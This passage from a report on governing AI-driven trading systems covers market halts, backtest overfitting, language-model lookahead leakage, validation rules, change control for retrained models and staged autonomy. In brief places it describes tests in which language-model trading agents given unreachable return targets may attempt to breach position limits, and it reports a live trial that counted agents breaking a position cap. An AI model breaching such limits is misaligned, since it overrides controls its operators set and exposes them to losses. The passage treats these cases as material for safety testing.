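Breeden raises the possibility of writing public policy goals into agents' objectives. For example, training could penalise an agent for selling into a falling market. The incentive problem is the same, because a firm that waited while others sold would get a worse price. Such a penalty, like one for breaching a risk limit, might also fail in conditions missing from the training data, such as a severe market-wide fall.

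A market-wide halt avoids these problems because it applies to everyone and does not require a diagnosis. For most of the trading day, US exchanges pause share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and they close for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. Breeden asked, as a research question rather than a proposal, whether agents might need a similar safeguard, such as market-wide kill switches, in case faulty models caused a collapse. The idea does not appear in the committee's November record.

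The existing halt thresholds are too high for many of the failures described here. The fall of just over 4% that followed Citigroup's mistaken sales would not have reached a 7% trigger, and the fall caused by the 50 desks' sales would be far below it. A much lower trigger would interrupt ordinary trading and might encourage people to sell early for fear of a halt. A halt also prevents firms from hedging or closing the positions they hold when it starts.

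Halting only AI systems could be worse. Exchanges would first need to know which orders came from such systems, and the halt would remove their buy orders as well as their sell orders, leaving other traders with fewer buyers just when they needed them. A short pause for all traders is safer, provided firms use it to check their positions and limits. If all 50 desks still had the same value-at-risk limit when trading resumed, they would start selling the same shares again.

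## What backtests and simulations can show

A firm can't stage a market-wide fall to see how its trading system would behave in one, so it has to test the system on recorded prices or in a simulated market before it trades real money. Both kinds of test can easily make a strategy look better than it is.

### How a backtest works

A backtest simulates how a strategy would have traded in the past. For the example desk, it repeats these steps for each past trading day:

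1. Give the learned model only the data that the desk could have had at that moment.
2. Turn the forecasts into orders, using the sizing rule and limits that the desk would use live.
3. Assume a price for each fill, and subtract the spread, fees and market impact.
4. Update the positions, record the profit and move to the next day.

The desk also has to refit the model as it goes, using only earlier data, which practitioners call walk-forward testing.

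Mistakes in the first step can make a model look much better than it is. With a daily volatility of 2%, a model that always predicted correctly whether the share would rise or fall the next day would gain 1.6% a day on average. If the next day's direction leaked into a worthless model's data on one day in 20, the model would appear to gain 0.08% a day, two-fifths of the desk's 0.2% forecast. Such leaks are hard to spot. Statistical agencies revise economic figures, so a database may hold numbers that nobody had at the time. Xia and colleagues point out that news archives often record when an article was published rather than when it reached a trading system.

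A backtest that uses a list of today's companies leaves out those that failed. Suppose a strategy invests equal amounts in 100 stocks that have each lost half their value. Over the next year, 90 of them rise 10% and the other ten become worthless. The strategy loses 1%, but a backtest on the 90 survivors shows a gain of 10%. To avoid this error, the desk needs a list of the stocks that traded on each past date, including the final losses on those that later stopped trading.

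### The Sharpe ratio and its error

Firms usually judge a backtest by its annual Sharpe ratio. With returns measured above interest on cash and about 252 trading days in a year, it is

Sharpe ratio = (average daily excess return ÷ standard deviation of daily returns) × √252

The desk's 200 positions have an expected profit of $118,000 a day after the cost of buying. If every pair of shares has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of daily profit is $1.98 million and the annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.95. A backtest that ignored market impact would overstate both the profit and the Sharpe ratio about threefold, at $356,000 a day and about 2.9.

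A Sharpe ratio from a short history is also very uncertain. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give its approximate standard error as

√((1 + SR² ÷ 2q) ÷ y)

where SR is the annual Sharpe ratio, q is the number of returns per year and y is the number of years. With daily data the term containing SR is tiny, so the standard error is about 1 after one year and 0.5 after four. The desk would need about 4.4 years of results before a ratio of 0.95 was two standard errors from zero. Recording profits every hour instead of every day would barely help, because the error depends on the number of years.

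This formula assumes that returns are independent and follow a bell curve. Real markets have calm and turbulent periods, and *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a standard error that allows for them.

### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

Researchers usually test several versions of a strategy, varying the inputs, the holding period and the sizing rule, then keep the one with the best backtest. That backtest will look good even if none of the versions has any predictive skill.

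Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 unrelated, worthless strategies on one year of data. Each true Sharpe ratio is zero, so the measured ratios follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Bailey and colleagues estimate the expected best of them from two points on that curve:

1. One strategy in 1,000 exceeds 3.09 by chance.
2. One in 2,718 (1,000 × e, where e is about 2.718) exceeds 3.38. The gap of 0.29 measures how much the best result tends to vary.
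3. The average of the best result is the first point plus 0.577 times the gap, or about 3.26. The number 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, which comes from the mathematics of extreme values.

In general, if Z(p) is the point on the bell curve with a share p of outcomes below it, the expected best of N strategies is about

(1 − 0.577) × Z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))

With y years of data, the researcher divides this by √y.

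| Worthless strategies tested | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | Expected best, 5 years | Years needed to bring the expected best down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 14.9 |

With five years of data, the best of 45 independent attempts will have an average ratio of 1, slightly above the desk's true ratio. Variations of the same idea tend to make and lose money at the same times, so 1,000 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent attempts.

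In *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (2016), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues demonstrate the effect with an online tool they built. The tool generates random prices and tries every combination of entry day, holding period, loss limit and direction. In their example, the best combination had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the prices used to choose it and −0.18 on new ones.

### Correcting for the search

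*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a correction for the number of strategies tried. The researcher takes the observed Sharpe ratio, subtracts the highest one expected if none of the strategies had any skill, and divides by the standard error, which accounts for skewed returns and extreme losses. The final figure is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the result.

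Suppose the desk tries 200 independent variations on five years of data and the best has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5. The best of 200 worthless strategies would have a Sharpe ratio of 1.24 on average. The observed ratio is only 0.6 standard errors higher, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.72. To reach 0.95, a common threshold, the desk would need an observed ratio of almost 2.0. If the other 199 trials are ignored, the ratio of 1.5 is 3.4 standard errors above zero and looks almost certain to reflect skill.

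A deflated ratio of 0.72 does not mean that the strategy has a 72% chance of working. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this kind of misreading among five common errors. Nor would luck produce such a result 28% of the time, since the best of 200 independent worthless strategies would reach 1.5 only about 8% of the time. The deflated ratio is stricter because it requires the winner to beat the best result expected from luck by a clear margin.

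The correction works only if the desk knows how many variations it tried, including those its researchers abandoned. This is a growing problem for systems that use language models to invent strategies, since they can run thousands of backtests unattended. Xia and colleagues found that few papers on such searches report the number of candidates tried.

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) takes a different approach and tests the selection process itself:

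1. Record the daily profits of every variation and cut the history into 16 equal blocks.
2. Use eight blocks to choose the variation with the best Sharpe ratio.
3. Rank that variation against the others on the remaining eight blocks.
4. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of repetitions in which the chosen variation ranks below the median on the remaining blocks. Choosing at random would give about 50%, and the researchers suggest rejecting a strategy if the figure exceeds 5%. In one of their examples, it was 74%. The chosen variations had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 on the eight blocks used to choose them, but lost money on the other eight in about 78% of repetitions. For a real investment strategy, the probability of overfitting was about 4%, and the chosen variations lost money on the other eight blocks in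 about 3% of repetitions.

This test compares strategy variations only with each other. If they all ignore market impact or use the same leaked data, the best one may stay near the top in every repetition, and the estimated probability of overfitting will be close to zero. The result is meaningful only if the desk has first corrected its data and cost assumptions.

A simpler safeguard is to hold back the final year of data and test the best strategy on it. Bailey and colleagues object that this test does not account for the number of attempts and that researchers already know roughly what happened in the held-back period. The objection is strongest when researchers use the same year repeatedly. If the desk tested 1,000 worthless strategies on it, about 160 would have a Sharpe ratio above 1 by chance. A single test on a year that nobody has looked at is fair, but it is weak evidence because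 the Sharpe ratio it produces has a standard error of 1.

Cross-validation makes better use of limited data by dividing the history into blocks, testing on each in turn and training on the rest. It can leak information when forecasts cover overlapping periods. Suppose a model predicts returns over the next 20 days and the test block covers forecasts made on days 501 to 600. The outcome of a training example from day 495 depends on prices from days 496 to 515, some of which also determine outcomes in the test block.

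Purged cross-validation removes the training examples whose outcomes overlap with those in the test block, which here are the examples from the 19 days before the block and the 19 days after it. An embargo then drops some more days after the block, because inputs such as moving averages still include prices from the block. The desk's one-day forecasts do not overlap, so they would need only the embargo. Even with both precautions, the model often trains on data from after the test period, so the desk still needs a walk-forward test to imitate live use.

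### Language models that already know the outcome

These methods assume that the researcher controls which data the model was trained on. That is usually true of a gradient-boosted tree that a firm trains itself. But a language model may have been trained on articles about a price movement that it has to predict in a backtest. Splitting the firm's own data by date does not remove what the model learned before the firm acquired it.

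In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading agents built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares in two half-year periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024. Their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second period, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower. The market rose by similar amounts in the two periods (13.8% and 13.4%), so its overall direction cannot explain much of the difference.

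A Sharpe ratio estimated from half a year of data has a standard error of about 1.4, so the fall for any one agent could be chance. The five agents' results are also not independent, because the agents used the same language model and traded in the same market. Returns that fall by half are still positive, although Li and colleagues describe the later returns as a "statistical zero".

Their direct test of memory is more convincing. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 on 2,000 questions they had written about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. Average scores ranged from 85% on price questions, where full marks required an answer within 1%, to 93% on questions about the effects of events. A model that can recall past closing prices this accurately can reproduce them in a backtest without forecasting.

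Li and colleagues also changed or removed the news, prices and indicators the agents received, and 69% to 82% of predictions stayed the same. They attribute this to memory, though an agent could also have good reason to ignore a change in one indicator.

Fine-tuning can add to the problem. When the researchers trained two smaller models on financial data that covered the test period, accuracy in that period rose from 52% to 72% for one and from 55% to 77% for the other. Both models' accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

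*DatedGPT* (2026) avoids leakage by training a separate model from scratch for each cutoff year, using about 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per model. To check for leakage, the researchers measured how well each model predicted text from different years. The model with a 2020 cutoff was steadily worse at predicting text from later years, which suggests that its training data contained little text from after 2020.

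The study also estimated a "lookahead premium", the part of a model's apparent predictive return that comes from information that was not yet available at the time of the prediction. The premium was 40 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for one base model, and 26 and 12 for two models trained to follow instructions. All three estimates were about four or more standard errors from zero. The study detected no premium in another family of models, probably because those models predicted returns poorly in general. Leakage can therefore be worse in a more capable model, because it has memorized more and makes better use of it.

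Training a large model for every past year takes a lot of compute. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) instead adjusts an existing model's answers by applying a penalty that depends on the company and date. Lower backtest returns alone would not show that the penalty works, because damaging the model's reasoning would lower them too. The researchers therefore also test general reasoning and check whether the adjusted backtest ranks models in the same order as their performance after the cutoff does. Xia and colleagues cite another approach, which hides company names and dates from the model.

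The cleanest backtest uses only data from after the model's training cutoff, but this leaves little history. A firm that adopts a model six months after its cutoff has half a year of clean data, and after each upgrade to a newer model, only data from after the new cutoff is clean. The same restriction applies to a conventional model that uses sentiment scores from a language model, because the scores may reflect later events.

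### Live benchmarks

Several research groups have tested agents on prices that did not yet exist when the models were trained. *AI-Trader* (2025) ran agents live in US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, and found that most had poor returns and weak risk management. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that high scores on standard language-model tests did not carry over to live trading. *StockBench* (2025) similarly found that high scores on tests of financial knowledge did not carry over to trading. Stronger models have appeared since, so the studies' rankings of models are out of date.

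Live tests avoid leakage, but most are far too short to measure skill. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), every agent started with the same capital and traded once a day at a fixed time, but the trial had run for only two months at publication. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from two months of trading has a standard error of about 2.4. If six agents with no skill took part and their results were independent, the highest of their Sharpe ratios would be about 3.1 on average.

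Of the two live trials described earlier, the one on prediction markets lasted only 57 days and the one with simulated money about 30. Neither was long enough to show what the agents would earn over a year, but the second produced useful safety evidence because it recorded how often its agents broke a position cap.

### Replay and simulated markets

Most backtests use historical replay, in which software plays back recorded prices or orders in sequence and estimates whether the strategy's orders would have filled. The replay does not show how other traders would have reacted to those orders.

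Suppose the desk replays its original 100,000-share purchase as 250 market orders of 400 shares. The recording always has at least 400 shares on offer at $50.01, one cent above the midpoint between the best bid and offer. Every order fills at that price, for a total cost of $1,000. If the price then rises by the forecast 10 cents, the replay shows a profit of $9,000. Under the square-root formula, the cost is about $15,800, resulting in the $5,800 loss calculated earlier. The desk can add an impact formula to the replay, but the estimated impact then comes from the formula, not the recording.

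An agent-based simulator replaces recorded market data with artificial traders. In ABIDES, which Nandi and colleagues used to check their own simulator, some traders might buy when the price falls below their estimate of a share's value, while others follow recent price movements. They send orders to a simulated exchange, where the strategy's own orders change what everyone sees next. The desk can run the same market with and without its strategy and measure the difference.

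The size of that difference depends on the artificial traders. If many of them follow price movements, a large purchase attracts more buyers and the price keeps rising, but if most trade on value, they sell as the price rises and it falls back. Before relying on the simulator, the desk can check it against known facts, for example whether an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. It should also repeat important tests with different mixes of traders, since no single mix is known to be right.

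| Safety question | Historical replay | Agent-based simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Does the order gate stop a duplicate order? | Yes, it can test this | Yes, it can test this |
| What would the system have tried to do on a past crash day? | Yes, up to the point where its own orders would have changed prices | Only if the simulator reproduces that day well |
| How far would the desk's own sales push the price? | No, unless someone adds an impact formula | Yes, but the answer depends on the artificial traders |
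| What happens if 50 desks sell at once? | No | Yes, with the same weakness |
| How large will the next crisis be? | No | No |

Backtests and simulations are more reliable for testing controls than for predicting profit. For example, the order gate should reject a duplicate order whether or not the simulated prices are realistic.

### Testing for safe behaviour

A profitable backtest is poor evidence of safety. Knight's router could have passed any test of a strategy's profit, because the fault was in the software that sent the orders. A firm therefore needs tests whose pass conditions do not depend on returns. ESMA says European rules require conformance tests, stress tests and scenario analysis, and that firms with more complex trading may need more extensive testing.

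| Test | What the firm does | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Connects to a venue's test system, then sends, changes and cancels orders | The firm and the venue agree on every order and fill |
| Capacity | Runs the system at twice its recent peak load | Orders, alerts and the kill function still work on time |
| Stress scenario | Simulates a crash, a trading halt or a jump in correlations | Exposure stays within its limits, or the system stops adding risk |
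| Corrupted input | Freezes a price, replaces it with −1, deletes a fill report or multiplies a forecast by 100 | The system rejects the input or stops, and no order exceeds a limit |
| Unreachable target | Gives a language-model agent a return target that no permitted trade can meet | The agent misses the target and attempts no breach |

A system that keeps trading on a frozen price should fail the test even if the trades happen to make money. As in TradeGauntlet, testers should count the orders the system attempted as well as those that got through.

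These tests can produce evidence much faster than tests of profit. If the desk runs 300 varied scenarios and sees no breach, it can be 95% confident that the breach rate for scenarios of that kind is below about 1%. A language-model agent may respond differently to the same prompt, so the desk should run each scenario several times. But no number of successful runs covers a fault that nobody thought to include. Every test in the table could miss a reversed forecast, and the order gate would miss it too.

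RTS 6 requires an annual capacity test at twice the six-month peak in messages and trades. ESMA considers the message test fairly straightforward. Testing trades is harder because it involves the full cycle from creating an order to processing it after execution, so ESMA asks for reasonable assurance rather than certainty.

The six-month window makes the test easier after a calm period. If the busiest minute in that window had 6,000 messages, the desk would test at 12,000, which would be too low if a minute in an earlier crisis had 20,000. A cautious firm would keep its highest load on record as a second minimum. It should also test bursts lasting a few seconds, since a system can handle a large daily total and still fall behind when many messages arrive together.

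### What published research reports

Studies of language-model trading agents report more about profit than about safety. Of the 80 studies that Xia and colleagues examined, 50 described how they split the data so that the training period came before the test period, 48 explained how they chose shares and handled failed companies, and 47 explained how decisions became trades.

Reporting was much more common among the 61 studies from the survey's later search than among the 19 from the first. Of the 61, for example, 48 described their time split, compared with two of the 19. Xia and colleagues caution against reading this as a trend because the two searches used different databases and they checked the first group more thoroughly. A study that describes its time split may still use a language model trained on text about the test period.

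Xia and colleagues found that papers often mention position limits, drawdown triggers and kill switches but rarely specify them in enough detail to reproduce. They do not give a count, so "rarely" is their judgement. Some newer studies do explicitly include stop-loss rules or risk limits in the design. Only one of the main studies focused on hallucination, in which a language model invents facts. An invented earnings report could lead an agent to take a large position before anyone checked it, so a firm should include false reports among its corrupted inputs.

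The survey recommends that papers state how quickly each safety trigger acts and how often it gives false alarms. Without those figures, a firm that adopts a published agent has to test for itself whether the agent's kill switch would have stopped a loss in time.

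## Validating the model and controlling changes to it

The researchers who build a trading model usually also run its backtests, and they want it to pass. Validation is a check by people who can judge the model more objectively. One check is not enough if the model retrains every week, because the desk will soon be trading on a version that nobody has examined.

### What SR 26-2 covers

The main US guidance on validation changed in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, which dated from 2011, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion of assets. It does not apply to hedge funds or independent trading firms, though they could use its methods.

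Under SR 26-2, a model is a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Simple arithmetic does not count, and neither does rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". Applied to systems like the example desk's, these definitions give roughly the following results:

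| Part of the system | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees that forecast returns | Yes |
| Check that compares an order's value with a fixed cap | No, this is simple arithmetic |
| Value-at-risk limit | Yes for the estimate, no for the comparison with the limit |
| Generative language model that scores news | No |
| Agent built on a language model that chooses orders | No |

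Software that the guidance doesn't cover can still be dangerous. Knight's order router, for example, would probably not have counted as a model because it followed fixed rules. Routers and order checks need thorough software testing instead.

The footnote is also no reason for a bank to ignore generative AI. A return forecaster that uses a language model's news scores is still a model, and its validators should assess those scores along with its other data. The regulators let each bank choose suitable controls for systems outside the guidance.

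In February, while SR 11-7 was still in force, FMSB argued that such guidance applied equally to AI and older techniques, and saw no clear need for separate AI rules. SR 26-2 weakens that argument for generative and agentic systems at US banks, but it does not affect the UK principles that FMSB also cited.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

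### How validation works

The Federal Reserve describes three components of validation: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, data and assumptions. At the example desk, a validator might ask why the share should rise by 0.2% and whether the forecast covers the same period as the trade. When no theory explains why a neural network's forecasts should work, the validator can compare the network with another model. If the network forecasts no better than a simple regression, the desk has little reason to accept the extra complexity.

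Outcomes analysis compares forecasts with what happened. One method is to plot actual returns against forecast returns and fit a straight line. A slope of 1 means that the forecasts are the right size on average, and a slope of 0.5 means that they are twice as large as they should be. An error that large would turn the desk's usual order from a profit into a loss. The share of forecasts with the correct direction would fall only from 54% to 52%, so tracking that share would barely reveal the problem.

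Ongoing monitoring continues these comparisons after release, with drift tests like the one described earlier. The firm should decide in advance how bad the results must be to justify adjusting or rebuilding the model.

The regulators also look for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts with enough influence to get a model changed. They say the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the validators' place in the organisation. That flexibility helps small firms, but a validator whose bonus depends on the strategy's profit is hardly independent. If validators have gone years without rejecting, restricting or altering a model, their challenge is probably weak.

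Sometimes a bank urgently needs a model before anyone has validated it. SR 26-2 allows for this if the bank compensates, for example by limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The desk could cap such a model at a tenth of its normal order size.

Validators also need to look at models together, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions. Suppose a data error halves the desk's estimate of a share's volatility, from 2% to 1%. The cost model then underestimates market impact, and the best order appears to be 71,100 shares, four times the correct size. That order loses about $2,400 on average. The risk model uses the same estimate, so it shows the position as twice as risky as the correct one, when it is four times as risky. A validator who tested each model separately on correct data would miss how the two errors combine.

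### When a change is material

European rules require firms to test an algorithm again after each material change. ESMA interprets this as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Firms must approve each material change and record when it happened. ESMA considers it good practice to think about retesting after six types of change:

| Type of change | Example at the desk |
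|---|---|
| Decision rules | A new formula for sizing positions |
| Execution | A switch from limit orders to market orders |
| Scope | Trading bonds as well as shares |
| Risk controls | Raising the $2 million cap on cumulative orders |
| Outside dependencies | A new price feed |
| Adaptive components | Retraining the return model on recent data |

Retraining counts as a potentially material change even if nobody touches the code. A desk that retrains its model every night therefore makes about 250 such changes a year, far too many for people to review fully. In its non-binding briefing, ESMA suggests only that firms consider retesting, so a firm could reasonably automate most comparisons and involve people only when a new version behaves differently enough from the last one. The main weakness of this approach, which ESMA warns about, is that small recalibrations can add up to a material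 change that nobody has tested.

Suppose the desk refits its volatility model every week. A new version can start trading automatically if its orders are within 2% of the previous version's on the same inputs. Each of ten refits slightly lowers the volatility estimate, which makes trading look cheaper and increases the order size by 1.5%.

| Refit | Order size, in shares | Change from the last version | Change from the approved version |
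|---|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 17,800 | – | – |
| 1st | 18,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 6th | 19,400 | 1.5% | 9.3% |
| 7th | 19,700 | 1.5% | 11.0% |
| 10th | 20,600 | 1.5% | 16.1% |

Each of the ten refits passes the 2% test, but together they increase the order size by 16%. A second limit of 10% on the total change since the last version people approved would stop the seventh refit.

The desk is unlikely to notice the change from its profits. If the share is still as volatile as before, expected profit per order falls by only about $12, because profit changes little near the best order size. But value at risk across 200 such positions with a correlation of 0.3 rises from $4.6 million to $5.3 million. The desk's estimate is only $5.0 million because it uses the lower volatility. If the market really has become calmer, the larger orders are justified and a reviewer can approve them.

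When refits change the order size in random directions, the changes mostly cancel out. Ten random changes of 1.5% each would typically move the order size by about 5%. A long calm period is more dangerous because it can push every refit in the same direction.

### A procedure for retraining

The desk could control these changes with the following procedure:

1. Save the training data, code, settings and fitted parameters (called weights in a neural network) under one version number, and attach that number to every order.
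2. Run a fixed set of scenarios through the new version, the last version and the approved baseline. Include ordinary days, past crises and corrupted inputs.
3. Compare total exposure, individual positions, the largest order and the number of attempted limit breaches.
4. Release the new version automatically only if it is within 2% of the last version and 10% of the baseline, and attempts no new breaches. Otherwise, ask someone outside the development team to approve it.
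5. Require approval for new inputs, markets, code or limits, even if the measured difference is small.
6. Keep the approved baseline ready to run, and practise switching back to it.

The saved files should be enough to reproduce the model's outputs, which FMSB treats as a minimum for validation. They also let the desk work out which version of the model made a bad trade and why.

Comparing only total exposure would miss some serious changes. If a new version reverses five of the desk's 200 long positions, total exposure stays at $180 million. But each reversal changes a position by $1.8 million, for a total of $9 million. That is 5% of the portfolio, well over the 2% tolerance.

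The 2% and 10% limits are only examples. Many training methods involve random choices, so two models fitted to the same data can differ. The desk should fit its model several times on identical data and measure how much the resulting orders vary. If they typically vary by 3%, most refits will exceed a 2% tolerance and go to review, and reviewers may start approving them without looking. Averaging several fitted models would reduce this noise.

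Each renewed approval creates a new baseline, so the model can still change a lot over several approvals. Three approved increases of 10% compound to about 33%. Reviewers should therefore also see the original version's results, and the order gate's fixed caps should not rise automatically with the model's orders.

Some models update continuously and have no separate versions to approve. The currency dealer in FMSB's example refines its models on live data, and FMSB says such updating needs real-time controls in addition to the usual validation and testing. A firm could approve the update rule, save a copy of the model every hour, and stop updates if the outputs move too far from the baseline.

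Switching back can also go wrong, as Knight found when it removed its new code. An old model may process a data feed incorrectly if the feed's format has changed since, so the desk needs to restore the matching data-processing code as well as the weights. The old version may also have quite different target positions and trade into them all at once. A temporary limit on turnover would spread out those trades.

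### What the FCA found at ten trading firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) gives some idea of how firms handle changes in practice. The regulator read the latest RTS 6 self-assessments and validation reports from ten firms that trade with their own money, requested more data and met the firms.

Most firms had a clear definition of a material change and a documented procedure for releasing algorithms. Some had not clearly documented the definition, and some boards received no information about releases. Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change, material or not. Some also checked for material changes that staff had missed. Without that check, a firm cannot tell whether its definition is too narrow or staff are misapplying it.

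Firms generally released algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many gave an established algorithm a full new review before using it in another market. A new review is especially sensible for learned models, because a relation between inputs and returns in one market may not exist in another.

Testing was less consistent. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or seemed to cover too few market conditions. Some firms considered conduct risks, such as manipulation, mainly after trading. Others quickly added new market shocks to their test data. A firm that does this should keep its old scenarios and run the approved baseline on the new ones, so it can still compare versions.

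The FCA mostly describes its findings as applying to "some" or "most" firms, and it relied heavily on the firms' own documents. The review also does not discuss retraining, so it is weak evidence of how firms control learned models. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA says it used attestations, which are formal commitments to make improvements, with two firms and had made no further data requests since finishing the review.

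### Does anyone need to understand the model?

FMSB and ESMA disagree about how far firms should try to explain complex models. FMSB would rely more on monitoring outputs and on controls outside the model. Its best argument is that a firm can measure a forecast's accuracy without knowing what produced it. If a neural network's volume forecasts are wrong by 10% on average, the desk knows how far to trust them in similar conditions. The order gate also limits the damage from a bad forecast, whether or not anyone can explain it. And explanations can mislead, as they did in some of the experiments on human approval.

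RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that the systems should be explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the systems' decisions. The best argument for this view is that people cannot challenge a system they do not understand. The FCA's review supports this argument. It found that compliance staff at some of the ten firms had limited technical knowledge, which made them less able to challenge trading behaviour.

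The two positions are closer than they sound, because a general understanding of a model does not require a reason for every order. A compliance officer can know which data the return model uses, what it predicts and when it has failed, without knowing why the system bought a particular share. FMSB also concedes that a firm that cannot explain its prices may struggle to show clients that they are fair.

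Output monitoring reveals some failures only after losses begin. Suppose the return model has learned to buy shares that have just fallen, because nearly every fall in its training data reversed within a day. Its forecasts may look accurate for months, until prices fall for two weeks and the model keeps buying. Accuracy scores also do not show whether a system places orders to mislead other traders.

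Before release, the desk could test whether the model keeps buying as prices fall by giving it an invented two-week decline. It could also shuffle one input at a time across past days and measure how much accuracy drops. If shuffling recent returns removes most of the accuracy, the model depends heavily on them. The shuffling test can understate an input's importance when another input carries similar information. Both tests help staff understand the model in general terms, even if its internal calculations are impossible to follow, but neither explains an individual order.

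A firm should expect this level of understanding before it approves a model. Once the model is trading, the firm should rely mainly on output monitoring and limits set outside the model. Behavioural tests are especially important for an agent built on a language model, because the reasons it writes are poor evidence of what it will do.

### Models from suppliers

Understanding a model is harder when another company built it. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports results from the October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA:

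| Survey result | Share |
|---|---|
| AI systems rated highly material that came from third parties | 53%, up from 35% in 2024 |
| Respondents with deep knowledge of third-party AI | 24% |
| Respondents with deep knowledge of AI built in-house | 77% |
| Respondents relying on suppliers' assurances and contracts | 81% |
| Respondents who found it difficult to apply model risk principles to suppliers' models | 54% |

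DIGIT also gives the 53% figure and reports that only about half of the firms in the full survey carried out ongoing monitoring. It notes the regulators' caution that comparisons with earlier surveys are limited because the respondents and scope differed, so the rise from 35% is less certain than it looks. The results cover all uses of AI in finance, not just trading. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems reported, so a few large firms may also strongly influence the 53%.

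Other evidence suggests that the lack of understanding is a real problem. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that the FCA worked with about 140 firms in 2025 and found that firms struggled to judge whether suppliers' AI fitted the firms' own risk frameworks. In its review of trading firms, the FCA found that some users of third-party algorithms poorly understood how the supplier had developed them. Such firms also relied on the supplier's simulation tests.

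ESMA says that a firm trading with a supplier's algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with the European rules, even if the supplier has promised by contract to meet technical requirements that the firm cannot meet itself. ESMA also expects the firm to help set the order limits, so that they reflect the firm's own risk appetite, and to have access to the supplier's test records.

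US regulators take a similar view of conventional models. SR 26-2 recommends that banks validate a supplier's model and monitor its results even when the supplier withholds its code, data or methods. The full text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, adds that a bank should document, justify and evaluate any changes it makes to customise the model.

A firm can do much of this without seeing the model's code. It can run its own scenarios through the supplied model and compare the forecasts with later returns. It can also send the model the same 100 test inputs every morning. If a conventional model's answers change, the supplier has probably changed the model. A language model's answers may vary even when the model hasn't changed. The firm would therefore need to send each input several times and compare the range of answers with the approved version's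 range.

The firm's contract with its model supplier should require notice of changes and let the firm stay on an approved version while it tests the next one. An upgrade can also make earlier improvements to an agent's prompt ineffective, since a reminder that helps one model may not help the next, as TradeGauntlet reports.

Suppliers also retire old versions, which leaves the firm with nothing to switch back to. Before relying on a supplied model, the firm should therefore have either a simpler, tested model of its own or a plan for closing the strategy's positions without a model.

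## Moving from advice to autonomous execution: stages and evidence

After validating a model, a firm still has to decide how much the system may do with the model's forecasts. It can decide in stages, giving the system more freedom as evidence accumulates and withdrawing that freedom when something goes wrong.

### Five stages

RTS 6 requires the items marked "required" in the table. Everything else in it is a proposal, including the stages themselves and every number.

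| Stage | What the system may do | Evidence needed to enter | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Read live data and record the orders it would have sent | Validation and backtests. Required: a test environment separate from live trading | An order that reaches a venue, or results nobody can reproduce |
| Advice | Show forecasts to a trader, who sets every term of the order | 60 days of shadow running in which forecasts were about the right size and every data fault raised an alert | A drift alarm, or an unexplained change in the forecasts |
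| Approval of each order | Propose complete orders and send those a trader approves | Required: conformance tests, preset limits and authorisation by a designated person. Proposed: an order gate that has stopped every planted fault | An attempt to breach a hard limit, or trading costs twice the forecast |
| Approval of exceptions | Send routine orders and hold unusual ones for a trader | 60 days of approved orders, a successful test of the kill function, and software that has flagged all of 60 planted faulty orders | A bad order that the software missed, or more exceptions than traders can review |
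| Autonomous execution | Send any order inside its operating envelope, and stop adding risk outside it | 250 days of live trading with no attempted breach, and an assurance case accepted by people outside the trading team | A breach of the envelope, a failed assumption in the assurance case, or a loss nobody can explain |

The operating envelope is the set of instruments, order sizes, venues and market conditions for which the firm has approved the system. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the system is acceptably safe within that envelope.

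Shadow running is good at exposing data faults and attempted breaches, but it can't measure fills or market impact because the system sends no orders. It is also a poor test of profitability, because a Sharpe ratio estimated from 60 days of returns has a standard error of about 2. The separate environment matters because test and live systems can mix by accident, as happened in 2011 when Knight's desk quoted prices from test data.

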